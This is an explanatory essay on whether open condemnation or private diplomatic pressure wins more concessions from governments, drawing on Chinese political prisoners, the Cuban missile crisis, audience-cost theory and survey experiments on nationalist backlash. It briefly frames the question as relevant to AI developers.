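# Public Censure and Private Pressure: Which Wins Concessions from States and AI Developers

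## What are public censure and private pressure, and how can their effects be told apart?

Public censure is open condemnation of a named target by states, international bodies or campaigners. Scholars and journalists often call it "naming and shaming". Private pressure consists of demands, threats and offers made to a target out of public view, and diplomats usually call it quiet diplomacy. Both aim to win a concession, which is a change in behaviour that the target would not have made, or not so soon, without the censure or pressure. Human rights groups and foreign ministries have long argued over which method to use on governments that jail their critics. Anyone who wants to change how a state or company uses, or withholds, a frontier AI system (one of the most capable AI models at a given time) faces the same choice.

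Gruffydd-Jones (2021), in *International Attention and the Treatment of Political Prisoners*, compares two Chinese prisoners and warns that anecdotes cannot tell us whether publicity works. In September 1993 China released Wei Jingsheng, its best-known dissident, nine days before the vote on Beijing's bid for the 2000 Olympics. Liu Xiaobo, a writer serving an eleven-year sentence, won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2010 and died in custody in 2017.

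In 1993 Beijing wanted something that outsiders were about to decide, and Wei had six months left to serve. Once the Nobel committee had named Liu, it had nothing left to grant or withhold. Liu still had about ten years to serve, and China was by then much stronger. A common view holds that open condemnation by many states hardens a target, while confidential talks between two parties win concessions. Liu's death fits that view and Wei's release does not, but neither case separates the effect of publicity from the effects of these other circumstances.

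### Four kinds of pressure

Pressure varies in more than its visibility. The political scientists Myrick and Weinstein, in *Making Sense of Human Rights Diplomacy*, also separate expressive pressure, which only states a complaint, from coercive pressure, which attaches an inducement to the demand. An inducement is a promised benefit or a threatened penalty. Crossing the two distinctions gives four kinds:

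| | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|
| **Expressive** | The US State Department criticises China's treatment of political prisoners in its annual human rights report | Several European governments send Beijing a letter about torture and keep it from the press |
| **Coercive** | The United States openly threatens China with economic sanctions over human rights | An envoy tells a minister in a closed meeting that an aid package depends on one prisoner's release |

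The envoy is hypothetical because well-documented examples of private coercion are scarce, but the letter is real. Andreas Bøje Forsby, writing in EuropeNow in 2018, reports that seven of the European Union's 28 members signed it in February 2017 and delivered it quietly to avoid media attention. A Canadian newspaper reported on it within a month, so a private message can become public without the sender choosing it.

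According to Myrick and Weinstein, the prospect of success depends on four conditions. The sender needs diplomatic relations with the target so that the two can bargain. The risk of backlash, in which criticism increases the criticised behaviour or support for it, must be low. The sender also needs leverage, meaning something the target wants or fears to lose. Finally, the sender must be willing to put the demand ahead of its competing interests, such as trade.

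Denmark's dealings with China show how the last condition can fail while talks continue. Its foreign minister said in 2015 that he did not believe in "megaphone diplomacy" and would raise human rights directly with his Chinese colleagues. But according to Forsby, human rights appeared once in the 46-page work programme the two governments agreed for 2017 to 2020. If such talks achieve little, the low priority given to human rights may explain it better than the privacy of the talks.

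These conditions also influence which method a sender picks. A government with no embassy in the target's capital can do little except condemn. A government with close ties has more to offer and more to lose from an open quarrel, so it will often prefer to talk privately. Private pressure may therefore have the better record partly because senders use it where success was already more likely.

### What the usual comparison mixes together

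The common view compares public condemnation by many states with confidential bargaining between two parties. These differ in whether the pressure is public, how many parties apply it, and whether they offer an inducement. If each feature has two settings, there are eight combinations, and the common view is based on two of them.

Each feature could matter by itself. Publicity may make it harder for leaders to give way, since backing down in public can hurt them politically, an effect known as an audience cost. It may also make holding out more damaging. An inducement changes what the target gains or loses by complying, whether or not anyone is watching. So if a confidential offer of aid frees a prisoner after a United Nations resolution has failed to, the release may be due entirely to the aid and not to the confidentiality.

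A larger group of senders is harder for the target to punish, but its members must first agree. In 1997 Denmark, with American encouragement, sponsored the annual resolution criticising China at the UN Commission on Human Rights, just as France, Germany and others were backing away from it. Beijing used the split to isolate Denmark and imposed political and economic sanctions on it. Disagreement also limited the 2017 torture letter, which did not go out in the name of the whole European Union because of resistance reportedly led by Hungary.

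In practice, these features do not always occur in the expected combinations. Forsby classifies Europe's human rights dialogue with China by format (unilateral, bilateral or multilateral) separately from style (public or non-public), and finds that European governments moved from public to non-public statements while continuing to favour multilateral settings. Because their approach has been private but multilateral, a poor result would count against private pressure without testing bilateral bargaining.

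### What counts as a concession

A change that follows pressure counts as a concession only if the pressure caused it or brought it forward. Wei's release in 1993 barely qualifies, because pressure can have brought it forward by six months at most. Amnesty International's *News Service 117/93* (1993) noted that he had nearly completed his fifteen-year sentence and was due for release in March 1994.

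He did not stay free for long either. *Chinese Dissident Is Back in Custody After ‘New Crimes’* (Los Angeles Times, 1994) reported in April that the police were holding him again. He had resumed writing for foreign newspapers, and in February he had met President Clinton's human rights envoy in a Beijing hotel. He reportedly advised the United States to insist on improvements before renewing China's favourable trade status. Chinese officials called the meeting a breach of his parole.

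Concessions differ in how much the target gives up and how long they last. In a token concession, the target gives up little and leaves the criticised practice in place. A reversible concession is one the target can withdraw when attention moves elsewhere. Wei's parole was both token and reversible. A lasting concession continues after the pressure has stopped, usually because the target has changed a rule or an institution, or has done something it cannot undo. China's formal abandonment in 2013 of "re-education through labour", under which officials could detain people for up to four years without trial, has the form of a lasting change, though whether foreign pressure contributed to it is a separate question.

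The classification can also depend on whose fate one measures. China released Wei a second time in November 1997, in the second year of a fourteen-year sentence, apparently on condition that he go into exile. For him this was a large and lasting concession. Human Rights Watch's *Wei Jingsheng Released* (1997) welcomed it as proof that China responded to sustained international pressure. But Sidney Jones, who directed the organisation's Asia division, judged that the release changed little in the overall human rights situation. Jones said that since 1989 Chinese leaders had followed a pattern of freeing someone when they needed to offer a concession and, when the political climate allowed, arresting a few more people as "bargaining chips for the next time around".

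If Jones was right, a count of releases overstates what pressure achieves, because some of those prisoners were jailed partly in the expectation of foreign bargaining. Gruffydd-Jones reports a related argument from the political scientist Emilie Hafner-Burton, that governments under scrutiny may free some dissidents and sign a few agreements while increasing repression in less visible ways. A researcher who looked only at the named prisoner would record a success in both cases.

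### Why the record misleads

Failed private talks usually leave no trace. The diplomat has nothing to announce, the target has little reason to mention a demand it refused, and the prisoner may never learn that anybody asked. Successes come to light more often, since a freed prisoner can speak and a government may want the credit. This can make private pressure look much more effective than it is. Suppose that governments raise 100 cases in private and win 20, and that 16 of the successes but only 4 of the 80 failures become known. The success rate among known cases would be 16 in 20, or 80 percent, while the true rate would be 20 percent.

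Some private successes also stay secret, because the target may insist on silence as part of the deal. Observers then see a prisoner's release but not the talks behind it, and may credit whichever public campaign was running at the time. Gruffydd-Jones could count mentions of Chinese prisoners in the *New York Times*, Amnesty's urgent appeals and State Department reports, but he had no comparable way to find out which prisoners foreign officials had raised in private. He says his analysis therefore reveals little about private diplomacy.

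The confidential human rights dialogue between the European Union and China left a usable record. For the Ludwig Boltzmann Institute of Fundamental and Human Rights' *Human Rights Dialogues as Instruments of EU Foreign Policy*, Katrin Kinzelbach reconstructed the talks from 1995 to 2009 using classified papers in the EU's archives in Florence, internal evaluations obtained under access-to-documents rules, and confidential interviews. She concluded that the dialogue's impact was limited at best and that China made only tactical concessions, in response to pressure rather than persuasion. Human Rights Watch's *Underestimating Bad Faith* (2014) quotes her later judgement that the regular closed meetings had turned the Chinese officials into "human rights dialogue professionals".

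This is good evidence against private talks that rely on argument. It is much less relevant to private bargaining that involves offers or threats, and Kinzelbach advised the EU to bring conditions back into its diplomacy, notably by putting China's reputation at stake.

A different distortion arises because senders often go public only after private pressure has failed. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to protect prisoners and civilians in armed conflict, follows this sequence as policy. Under its *Action by the International Committee of the Red Cross in the event of violations* (2005), delegates always begin with confidential talks with those responsible for violations. If the talks fail, the ICRC may discreetly ask other governments to use their influence, or may state publicly that the talks are going badly, without describing the violations in detail.

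Open condemnation is exceptional and must meet four conditions: the violations are major and either repeated or likely to recur; delegates saw them or reliable sources established them; confidential efforts have failed; and publicity serves the interests of the people affected.

In a hypothetical set of 100 cases that go through a procedure of this kind, private talks resolve 40. The sender publicises the other 60, and 12 of those targets then give way. A raw tally gives private talks a success rate of 40 percent and public censure 20 percent. But the sender used censure only on targets that had already refused in private, and censure may have won 12 concessions that talks could not. The selection problem is that cases senders handle publicly and privately differ from the start, so their outcomes cannot simply be compared.

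Selection can also make publicity look more effective than it is. Among the detainees Gruffydd-Jones studied, 39.5 percent of activists, journalists and lawyers received some international attention, compared with an average of 2.3 percent of the others. His preliminary analysis also suggests that democracy activists and lawyers were more likely than average to leave custody before sentencing, while Tibetans and followers of the Falun Gong religious movement, whom foreign organisations publicised far less, were less likely to. In an unadjusted comparison, publicity would appear to have caused releases that were partly due to who the prisoners were.

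Many cases involve both methods. Gruffydd-Jones points out that a prisoner who appears in a State Department report has almost certainly come up in closed meetings too, and he doubts that the two tactics should be treated as opposites. When Wei left China in 1997, Human Rights Watch thanked the Clinton administration, other governments and individual campaigners, and described the release as a direct outcome of President Jiang Zemin's visit to Washington. Nobody can tell from this case alone how much the campaigners and the summit each contributed.

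Finally, the target may have planned the change already. Chinese police sometimes detain people for a few days around a sensitive date, intending from the start to release them, which is why Gruffydd-Jones left out detentions of fifteen days or less. Wei's sentence already provided for his eventual release. Human Rights Watch (1994) argued that China timed its releases of dissidents to manipulate world opinion, and gave Wei's as the example. The timing is decent evidence that foreign opinion affected the date of his release, but it cannot show that foreign opinion decided whether he would be released.

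### What a good comparison would need

An ideal test would use a large set of similar cases and a complete list of attempts to influence them, including private attempts that failed. Researchers would assign methods at random and vary visibility, the number of senders and the inducement one at a time. They would decide in advance what counted as a concession and follow each case long enough to detect reversals, such as a re-arrest. Foreign ministries do not assign methods to prisoners' cases at random, so scholars look for substitutes for this test.

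The most common method is to compare similar cases. Gruffydd-Jones matches publicised prisoners with unpublicised ones of the same occupation, location, type of case and year of detention. Myrick and Weinstein study #Freethe20, an American campaign for women imprisoned for political reasons. Their appendix documents the women the campaign featured and a longer list from the selection process. Officials thought the women on the longer list worth considering, so they should resemble the featured women more than a random sample of prisoners would. Matching cannot adjust for factors that nobody recorded, such as an official's hunch that a certain government was ready to make a deal.

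Gruffydd-Jones therefore adds a kind of placebo group, prisoners profiled by Chinese Human Rights Defenders. This small organisation in Washington profiles much the same sorts of prisoner as Amnesty but reaches far fewer people. Between 2008 and 2017 the *New York Times* mentioned it 13 times and Amnesty 1,410 times. If campaigners merely pick prisoners who would have been released anyway, both organisations' prisoners should do well, whereas if attention itself helps, only Amnesty's should. The test is imperfect, since Amnesty has more formal criteria and its prisoners come from a wider spread of places.

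He also uses dates that did not depend on any prisoner's case. Governments generally schedule high-level meetings between the United States and China well ahead, so an increase in releases within four weeks of one is unlikely to reflect which prisoners campaigners had chosen. This deals with much of the selection problem, but it does not separate the effects of public censure and private pressure, because a summit brings reporters and closed-door bargaining at the same time.

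Matched comparisons have the same difficulty. If no newspaper mentioned a prisoner, everyone abroad may have ignored the case, or an ambassador may have raised it at every meeting. Comparing publicised with unpublicised cases can therefore show whether publicity adds anything to whatever else is happening. To learn whether publicity works better than private bargaining, a researcher would also need the ambassadors' notes.

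## Why might a government concede in private what it refuses in public?

Political scientists don't have the ambassadors' notes, so they have approached the problem through theory. They ask what a target loses by giving way and by holding out, and how an audience changes each loss. Most of this work uses game theory and concerns crises that could end in war. The stakes in those crises are far higher than in a dispute over one prisoner, but in both, a sender has to make its threat believable and a target has to decide whether to comply.

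### Why a public threat is easier to believe

A government willing to fight over an issue wants its opponent to know this, since the opponent may then settle. A government that is bluffing has the same reason to make a threat, so the opponent learns little from the threat alone. *Bargaining in Public* (Wu, 2017) describes the usual solution, a costly signal, in which a determined government accepts some extra loss that a bluffing one would not.

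Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, modelled a public confrontation between two leaders, each of whom can attack, back down or escalate at any moment. A leader who backs down incurs a domestic audience cost, which grows as the confrontation goes on. Voters may feel that the leader has damaged the country's honour or made its future threats less believable.

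A bluffer should therefore back down early, while retreating does little damage. If a leader keeps escalating in front of the voters, the opponent can infer that the leader probably means to fight, or will soon find fighting less painful than retreating. In equilibrium, when neither leader could do better by changing strategy alone, each learns this way whether the other prefers war to a settlement.

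Fearon also concluded that military strength and interests that everyone can observe have no direct effect on who backs down once a crisis has begun, presumably because both leaders took them into account before entering it. The leader whose audience would punish a retreat more is less likely to back down, and Fearon expected this to favour democracies.

If he is right, a private threat should carry little weight, because the sender can drop it without voters noticing. That makes it hard to explain why governments put so much effort into private diplomacy.

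### How secrecy helps the target give way

*Efficient Secrecy* (Kurizaki, 2007) offers an explanation in which the target of a threat also has an audience. In its game, a challenger wants something that the target has. The challenger decides whether to make a threat, and whether to make it in public or in private. The target then yields or resists. If it resists, the challenger either carries out the threat or backs down, and the target does not know in advance which.

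When a threat is public, a challenger who backs down and a target who yields both face audience costs, meaning disapproval from their own publics. This discourages challengers from bluffing, so the target can fully believe the threat. A private threat may well be a bluff, because the challenger can drop it without its public noticing. But the target's public doesn't see it give in either, so conceding does it less political damage.

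Kurizaki found that a private threat can be as effective as a public one at making the target give in, even if the target is less convinced that the challenger will carry it out. A target may sometimes yield to a bluff in private, and accept this rather than risk a war over something that is not worth one. Kurizaki's example is the dispute over the border between Alaska and Canada, which Britain and the United States settled in 1903 after private threats from President Theodore Roosevelt.

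### A worked example

A simple inequality captures the target's side of this argument. It is an illustration and not Kurizaki's own model. The target yields when

v + a < p × c + s

Here v is the value to the target of what the sender asks for, and a is the extra loss the target suffers because others see it yield. On the other side, p is the chance that the sender carries out the penalty, c is the size of the penalty, and s is the loss that publicity inflicts until the target complies. In private, a and s are both zero.

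Suppose v is 4, a is 3 and c is 10, and the target puts the chance of the penalty at 0.6 after a public threat and 0.5 after a private one.

| Demand | Loss from yielding | Expected loss from refusing | Target's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, with no cost of exposure | 4 + 3 = 7 | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | Refuses |
| Private | 4 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | Yields |
| Public, with a cost of exposure of 2 | 4 + 3 = 7 | 6 + 2 = 8 | Yields |

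The public threat is more believable than the private one, yet without a cost of exposure it fails.

To see when going public adds pressure, subtract the loss from yielding from the expected loss from refusing, once for each method. In private the result is c times the private p, minus v. In public it is c times the public p, plus s, minus v and a. The public figure is larger only when

s + c × (gain in p) > a

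In the example, the gain in p is 0.1, which is worth 1, so publicity adds something only if s exceeds 2. When s is exactly 2, the public demand succeeds by the same margin as the private one. The condition does not include the value of the thing demanded, so how much the target cares about it determines whether pressure will be enough, but not which method applies more pressure.

The inequality also covers expressive pressure, which carries no penalty, so p × c is zero. A private complaint can then succeed only if the argument itself changes how much the target values what it is asked to give up. This fits Kinzelbach's finding that the confidential dialogue between the European Union and China achieved little by persuasion. A public complaint can succeed only if s is greater than v + a, which is 7 in the example.

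A sender can also combine the methods by asking in private and threatening to publicise a refusal. If v rises to 6 and s stays at 2, an ordinary private demand fails because the target loses 6 by yielding and 5 by refusing. A public demand also fails because those losses become 9 and 8. But a target that expects exposure if it refuses will compare a loss of 6 from yielding privately with a loss of 8 from refusing once the demand is public, so it should yield. Some governments may settle trade complaints before a ruling for the same reason.

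The number of senders affects the inequality only indirectly, by changing its terms. A coalition may, for example, be able to impose a larger penalty, but each extra member also makes it harder to keep a demand private.

The real values of a and s are hard to measure, and the sender's own behaviour can change them. *A Preference for War* (Trager, 2024) presents evidence that belligerent language from a foreign leader makes a compromise look like an imposition, which pushes the leaders it targets towards war. Survey experiments on foreign criticism sometimes find a similar backlash. A loud demand may therefore make both yielding and exposure more damaging for the target.

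### The missiles in Turkey

The standard example of a private concession comes from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The United States had discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and was blockading the island. On 26 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, implied in a letter that he would remove them if the United States promised not to invade. In a second letter, which arrived the next morning, he demanded that the United States also withdraw its Jupiter nuclear missiles from Turkey, a NATO ally.

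President Kennedy's formal reply offered only a promise not to invade Cuba. That evening he sent his brother Robert, the attorney general, to give the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, a further message orally. According to Dobrynin's cable to Moscow, which the National Security Archive has published in translation, Robert Kennedy said the president saw no insurmountable difficulty in withdrawing the missiles from Turkey but could say nothing about it in public. He added that the withdrawal would take four to five months and that only two or three people in Washington knew of the offer besides his brother and himself.

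In the inequality, v was low for the Jupiters because they were obsolete and the president had wanted them out before the crisis. Refusing outright risked nuclear war, but yielding in public would also have been very damaging, largely because of how allies would react. Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin that announcing a withdrawal "would seriously tear apart NATO". McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, later recalled that everyone in the room had worried about a public bargain struck under pressure, apparently at Turkey's expense.

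Both sides in this case used public and private pressure, so it does not show that private pressure works better. Khrushchev gave way publicly, under a blockade and the threat of an attack, while Kennedy gave way in secret. Theodore Sorensen, the president's speechwriter, said Kennedy thought it would help Khrushchev if he could tell his colleagues in the Soviet leadership that the missiles in Turkey would be removed. A secret concession can therefore help the side that receives it, provided a few insiders are allowed to know about it.

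It is also uncertain how much Kennedy conceded. He already wanted to remove the missiles, so the pressure may mainly have led him to do it sooner. Bernstein, in *Cuban Missile Crisis*, describes a "hedged promise" and notes that the documents do not establish what Kennedy would have done if Khrushchev had not retreated. Kennedy might eventually have accepted a public trade.

The administration spent months carrying out the bargain while concealing it (National Security Archive, 2023). It told Turkey and Italy that it was modernising NATO's nuclear forces by replacing the Jupiters with submarine-launched Polaris missiles. It withdrew the Italian Jupiters, which the two men had never discussed, to make the Turkish withdrawal less conspicuous. It also reversed planned aid cuts to reassure the Turkish military. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, refused to tell the official in charge why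 he had given him the job. The last Jupiter in Turkey came down on 24 April 1963.

Secrecy therefore reduced the damage from yielding without eliminating it, and the secrecy was weak in places. In *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Burr and Nuti quote Henry Kissinger's observation that "almost everyone" in Italy's leadership believed that the superpowers had made a deal.

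The secrecy did other harm later. During the crisis, Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, had suggested trading bases, and the Saturday Evening Post portrayed him as an appeaser for it. According to Foreign Policy's *How JFK Sacrificed Adlai Stevenson* (2022), later accounts indicate that Kennedy had conferred with the reporters as they wrote the story. Kennedy then sent Stevenson a note regretting the "unfortunate fuss". The public came to believe that firmness had won and that Stevenson was weak for proposing a trade, although Kennedy had made one himself.

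Leslie Gelb, a former president of the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that this myth made it harder for later presidents to do what common sense required (Gelb and Gwertzman, *Lessons From the Cuban Missile Crisis*). Sestanovich disputes Gelb's account in *Of Myths and Missiles* (2012). The military historian Eliot Cohen makes a related argument, according to a United States Institute of Peace report, that overconfidence among presidential aides after the crisis led to disastrous decisions, above all in Vietnam.

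The secret can explain only part of this. Bundy, McNamara and Secretary of State Dean Rusk all knew about the trade involving the Turkish missiles and helped run the war in Vietnam, so they were not misled by ignorance of it. Secrecy more plausibly misled voters, journalists and later officials, though its effect is hard to separate from everything else that made compromise unpopular during the Cold War.

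### Do people believe public threats more?

Fearon's argument implies that going public increases p. *Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats* (2024) reports a direct test of this. In a conjoint experiment, 1,203 American citizens judged how likely a country was to stand firm in hypothetical international crises with randomly varied features. Both private and public threats made participants think it more likely, and public threats did so slightly more.

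The effect of public threats also depended on domestic conditions, such as how hawkish the public was and how unpopular the leader was, as it should if audience costs are responsible. This supports Fearon's mechanism, although the effect was small. The participants were also ordinary citizens reading a short description, whereas a foreign ministry has intelligence reports, past dealings and many other messages to consider.

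Katagiri and Min (2018), in *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, studied how actual officials reacted. They collected over 18,000 declassified documents on the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1963, when the Soviet Union repeatedly threatened Western access to West Berlin. State Department cables recorded what Soviet officials said in private, and an American monitoring service had translated their public statements. Internal White House papers showed how seriously Washington took the danger. Katagiri and Min also used newspaper reports to identify 91 hostile actions, mostly the other side holding up military convoys.

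They split the documents into passages of about 300 words and classified some 1,900 by hand, according to whether each expressed Soviet willingness to use force or recorded a perception of it. A statistical model trained on those passages then classified the rest. This let them test whether White House concern was higher in weeks with more threats.

Hostile actions had the largest effect. In the models that count only statements by senior Soviet officials, one more hostile action eventually raised the number of worried White House documents by 12 to 15 percent of its weekly average. One more private threat raised it by 5 to 8 percent. The estimate for a public threat was 2 to 3 percent, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

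One explanation is that public statements are noisier than private messages. Soviet leaders spoke in public to their own citizens, their allies and several Western governments at once. A monitoring service recorded over 10,700 Soviet items on Berlin alone. Private messages were fewer and had one intended reader. When Kennedy welcomed a confidential correspondence with Khrushchev in October 1961, he wrote that the letters could be free of Cold War polemics.

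The evidence that private statements were more credible than public ones is weaker than the evidence that actions were more credible than both. For senior officials, the estimate for public threats is so imprecise that the true effect could be as large as that of private ones. There is also a selection problem, since Soviet officials may have kept private channels for the threats they meant most seriously. Katagiri and Min measured whether Washington believed the threats, not whether it made concessions because of them.

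Private threats may be believable even without an audience because making one is risky. Trager (2024), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, points out that a threat can damage the whole relationship between two states. A government that does not care much about the issue has reason to avoid that risk, so making a threat is evidence that it cares. Framel (2023), in *Assessing Credibility*, concluded that during the Cuban missile crisis Kennedy and Khrushchev each knew the other might bluff in private but still gave some weight to his private statements.

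Together, the two tests suggest that publicity changes p only a little and does not always raise it. If going public lowered p from 0.5 to 0.4 in the worked example, s would have to exceed 4 before publicity added any pressure. If p changes little, whether to go public depends mostly on how much exposure would hurt the government compared with yielding in public.

### Do audience costs exist?

Some scholars doubt that voters punish leaders for backing down in the way Fearon supposed. Katagiri and Min cite sceptics including the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who examined a dozen great-power crises and found no evidence of such audience costs.

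Wu gives a more recent example. In 2012 President Obama said that the movement or use of chemical weapons in Syria would cross "a red line". A year later, despite evidence that the Syrian government had used them against civilians, Obama called off a strike and turned to Congress, which had no interest in authorising one. Some people criticised the retreat, but it did him little political harm because few Americans wanted another war in the Middle East.

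Wu concludes that leaders may suffer for being inconsistent, but also for choosing a war that the public does not want. When voters oppose the war, publicity can make it easier to back down, which makes the threat of war less believable. Wu's model therefore predicts that leaders who depend heavily on public opinion will sometimes show resolve by keeping a dispute quiet. In 1970 the Nixon administration played down its discovery that the Soviet Union was building a submarine base at Cienfuegos in Cuba, and reached an agreement without a public confrontation.

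In *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, Trager (2024) discusses survey experiments by the political scientist Michael Tomz, who found that backing down did a leader more political damage once fighting had begun. But Tomz found no evidence that a president could increase that damage beforehand through displays of force. This raises a narrower doubt about Fearon's account, in which leaders do something similar, making retreat more damaging step by step before any fighting starts.

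The historical record cannot settle how large audience costs are. Kurizaki and Whang's *Detecting Audience Costs in International Disputes* explains why. Leaders who expect severe punishment for backing down will avoid doing so, and may avoid making the threat in the first place. Historians will therefore mostly observe retreats by leaders who expected to get away with it, as Obama largely did. Audience costs could be substantial and still rarely appear in the record.

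If voters care little about consistency, public threats gain less credibility from the sender's audience and secrecy protects the target less, so both parts of the theory are weaker. But a target may have reasons other than voters to avoid yielding in public. Kennedy's were largely about NATO, and a government may also fear that one visible concession will encourage other critics to make demands.

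### What a private promise is worth

Secrecy makes it easier for a government to concede, but also easier for it to break its word. Anyone can quote a broken public promise, whereas the other side of a private deal must first prove that the promise existed, and may forfeit the deal by doing so. Robert Kennedy had instructions to tell Dobrynin that any Soviet reference to the assurance on Turkey would void it.

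Khrushchev tried to protect himself by putting the oral bargain in writing. On 28 October, while publicly ordering his missiles home, he sent Kennedy a private letter that acknowledged "the delicacy involved", as quoted in The Nation's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (2022). Robert Kennedy handed the letter back to Dobrynin. Bundy later wrote that the Americans "denied in every forum that there was any deal". Robert Kennedy's memoir of the crisis, published in 1969, left out the explicit bargain he had recorded in his diary. Sorensen, who edited the book, admitted twenty years later that he had removed it.

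The promise survived partly because the Soviet government could find out whether the Jupiters were still in Turkey, and because Kennedy wanted them gone anyway. He also kept it quickly. Only nine Americans had been in the room when he decided, and Vice President Lyndon Johnson was not one of them. If the withdrawal had still been unfinished when Johnson became president in late November 1963, he would have inherited a secret commitment that few officials knew about. A private promise to stop mistreating prisoners is harder to check, since outsiders cannot easily inspect the cells, and the government must keep it for years.

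Secrecy also causes trouble when a deal needs wider support. According to a report on a Tufts University event about secret diplomacy, citizens who feel blindsided by a deal may refuse to ratify it. Mediators who cannot reveal who is obstructing the talks may take the blame for the lack of progress, and either side can leak true or false details to disrupt the negotiations.

A leak also imposes the penalty for yielding in public after the target has already yielded. A careful target will allow for this by adding the chance of a leak, multiplied by a, to the loss from a private concession. With the numbers in the worked example, it would accept the private demand only if it put the chance of a leak below one in three.

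## Does foreign criticism turn a country's own public against the demand?

Foreign criticism can make holding out more damaging for a government if it turns citizens against their leaders, or make yielding in public more damaging if it turns them against the critic. Researchers have studied this mainly through survey experiments, in which they show a report of criticism to randomly chosen people, show others a different version or none, and compare the answers.

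### Three routes, and how each can reverse

Gruffydd-Jones (2026), in *Who Reads Criticism Matters*, describes three ways criticism could lead citizens to press for change. The simplest is by changing their views on the issue. They learn that their government has performed badly, think less of the policy and want it changed. Criticism could also change their views of the government as a whole. People who have already made up their minds about the policy, or don't care about it, may still take foreign disapproval as a sign that their leaders are worse than they thought. Finally, criticism could increase support for activists. Citizens may keep their opinion of the policy but come to see local campaigners and outside investigators as more legitimate.

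People may treat foreign criticism as an attack, whereas the argument so far assumes they treat it as information. According to social identity theory, people draw part of their self-esteem from the groups they belong to, so those with a strong attachment to their nation can take criticism of it personally. They then look for reasons to reject the criticism, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. Thinking up counterarguments can leave them surer than before that the policy is right. They may also support the government more strongly, or become hostile to anyone who criticises the country, including local activists.

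In *Citizens and Condemnation* (2018), Gruffydd-Jones reviews psychological studies that support this account. In one, people who identified with a group spent much longer reading a passage that criticised it. Other research found that people reject criticism more readily from outsiders than from insiders, but believe praise from both equally easily. In *Backlash against human rights shaming* (2019), Snyder expects anger and resistance especially when cultural outsiders appear to condemn local social practices.

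Criticism can also build support for reform and provoke a backlash at the same time. Gruffydd-Jones and Terman (2019), in *Human Rights Shaming, Domestic Activism, and Nationalist Backlash*, found both effects in a nationally representative sample of Americans. Criticism over human rights raised some groups' stated support for reform, but it also increased nationalist feeling and hostility towards campaigners at home and abroad.

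### American opinion and the Paris Agreement

In *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, Tingley and Tomz (2022) found that foreign criticism over climate policy increased public support for compliance, as campaigners hope it will. Their first experiment, in 2018, had 2,884 American participants, who all read about a future in which the United States had joined the Paris Agreement and pledged to cut its carbon emissions by 25 percent. Tingley and Tomz varied what the government did next, and whether "many countries" said that the United States should be ashamed of itself.

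| What the US government did | Approval without criticism | Approval with criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Passed no new laws | 17% | 16% |
| Cut emissions by 5 percent | 64% | 42% |
| Cut emissions by 25 percent, as pledged | 73% | 70% |

Criticism mattered only when the government had done part of what it promised. Tingley and Tomz had expected this, because people feel ambivalent about a half-kept promise and are easier to persuade. Most participants disapproved of doing nothing whether or not foreigners complained, and a government that had kept its pledge had a good answer to its critics. When the cut was 5 percent, criticism lowered approval by 24 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans, so even the more sceptical party showed no sign of a backlash.

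Without foreign criticism, a government that moved from partial to full compliance would gain 9 points of approval. If other countries criticised it only when it fell short, it would gain about 30 points. But if a government had done nothing, criticism gave it little extra reason to start, because its approval was already low. Campaigners may therefore get less from a public that already condemns its government's conduct than from one that is undecided.

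### Backlash in China and Israel

Gruffydd-Jones (2018) found the opposite in China, where he showed citizens foreign criticism over women's rights. When the critic was the United States, respondents became significantly more likely to think that China respected those rights well enough, and less willing to sign petitions for improvements. Criticism from the African Union had no effect. American criticism also lost its effect when respondents learned that it explicitly targeted the Chinese government and not the country as a whole, which fits the idea that people were defending their nation.

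*Whose critique matters?* (Abramson, Menon and Gitlin, 2024) found a similar pattern among Jewish Israelis. According to UC Merced's *Study Examined How Jewish Israelis React to Human Rights Criticism* (2024), the researchers surveyed more than 2,000 people in autumn 2021. Participants read a statement that Israel was responsible for the Palestinians' dismal condition and must act to change it. The speaker was an Israeli, a Jewish American or another American, and addressed either an Israeli or an international audience.

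Respondents who read criticism from an American, Jewish or not, were less supportive of improving Israel's human rights practices than those who read no criticism. Criticism from an Israeli did not have this effect. Respondents thought Jewish Americans had better intentions than other Americans, but criticism from Jewish Americans still caused a backlash. The critic's audience made little difference, except that Israelis who spoke abroad seemed less constructive than those who spoke at home.

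The effect may not be stable even within one country. Abramson and Menon ran two further experiments in Israel during its war with Hamas. According to a UCLA summary, criticism from Jewish-American organisations mostly neither persuaded Israelis nor provoked a backlash. The exception was criticism from J Street, a centre-left group, which increased support for condemning settler violence, perhaps the least demanding of the policies in question.

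Gruffydd-Jones also cites research from Brazil as evidence that nationalists are especially prone to backlash. Matias Spektor, Umberto Mignozzetti and Guilherme Fasolin ran two experiments there in January 2020, each with a representative sample of about 2,000 people. Williamson explains in *How citizens’ nationalist sentiments shape responses to foreign climate criticism* that participants read that other countries had criticised Brazil's handling of the Amazon, then read a possible reply and said whether they agreed with it. Strong nationalists were more supportive than others of rejecting the criticism and less supportive of expressing regret.

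But New Security Beat's *Does Foreign Climate Shaming Lead to Nationalist Backlash?* reports that the vast majority of nationalists chose only to reject the criticism, not to defy it by recommitting to the conduct that others object to. The study shows that nationalists and others want different replies to criticism. It can't show that criticism made anyone more hostile to protecting the forest, because everyone in the study read about criticism.

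The clear cases of backlash are therefore China and Israel, and both concern human rights. Their governments have often presented such criticism as an attack on the nation, while the Americans in the climate study were judging a promise their own government had made. Either difference could explain the contrasting results. The choice of questions could too, since Tingley and Tomz asked about approval of the government's conduct and not about national pride or activists. *Catching flies with vinegar or honey?* reports another experiment, on a hypothetical treaty banning explosive weapons, in which foreign praise raised public support for joining but shaming did not.

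### Who would have read the criticism?

The researchers in these experiments decided who read the criticism, whereas in ordinary life people can skip it and many never see it. This difference matters most if people who seek out the criticism react to it differently from everyone else.

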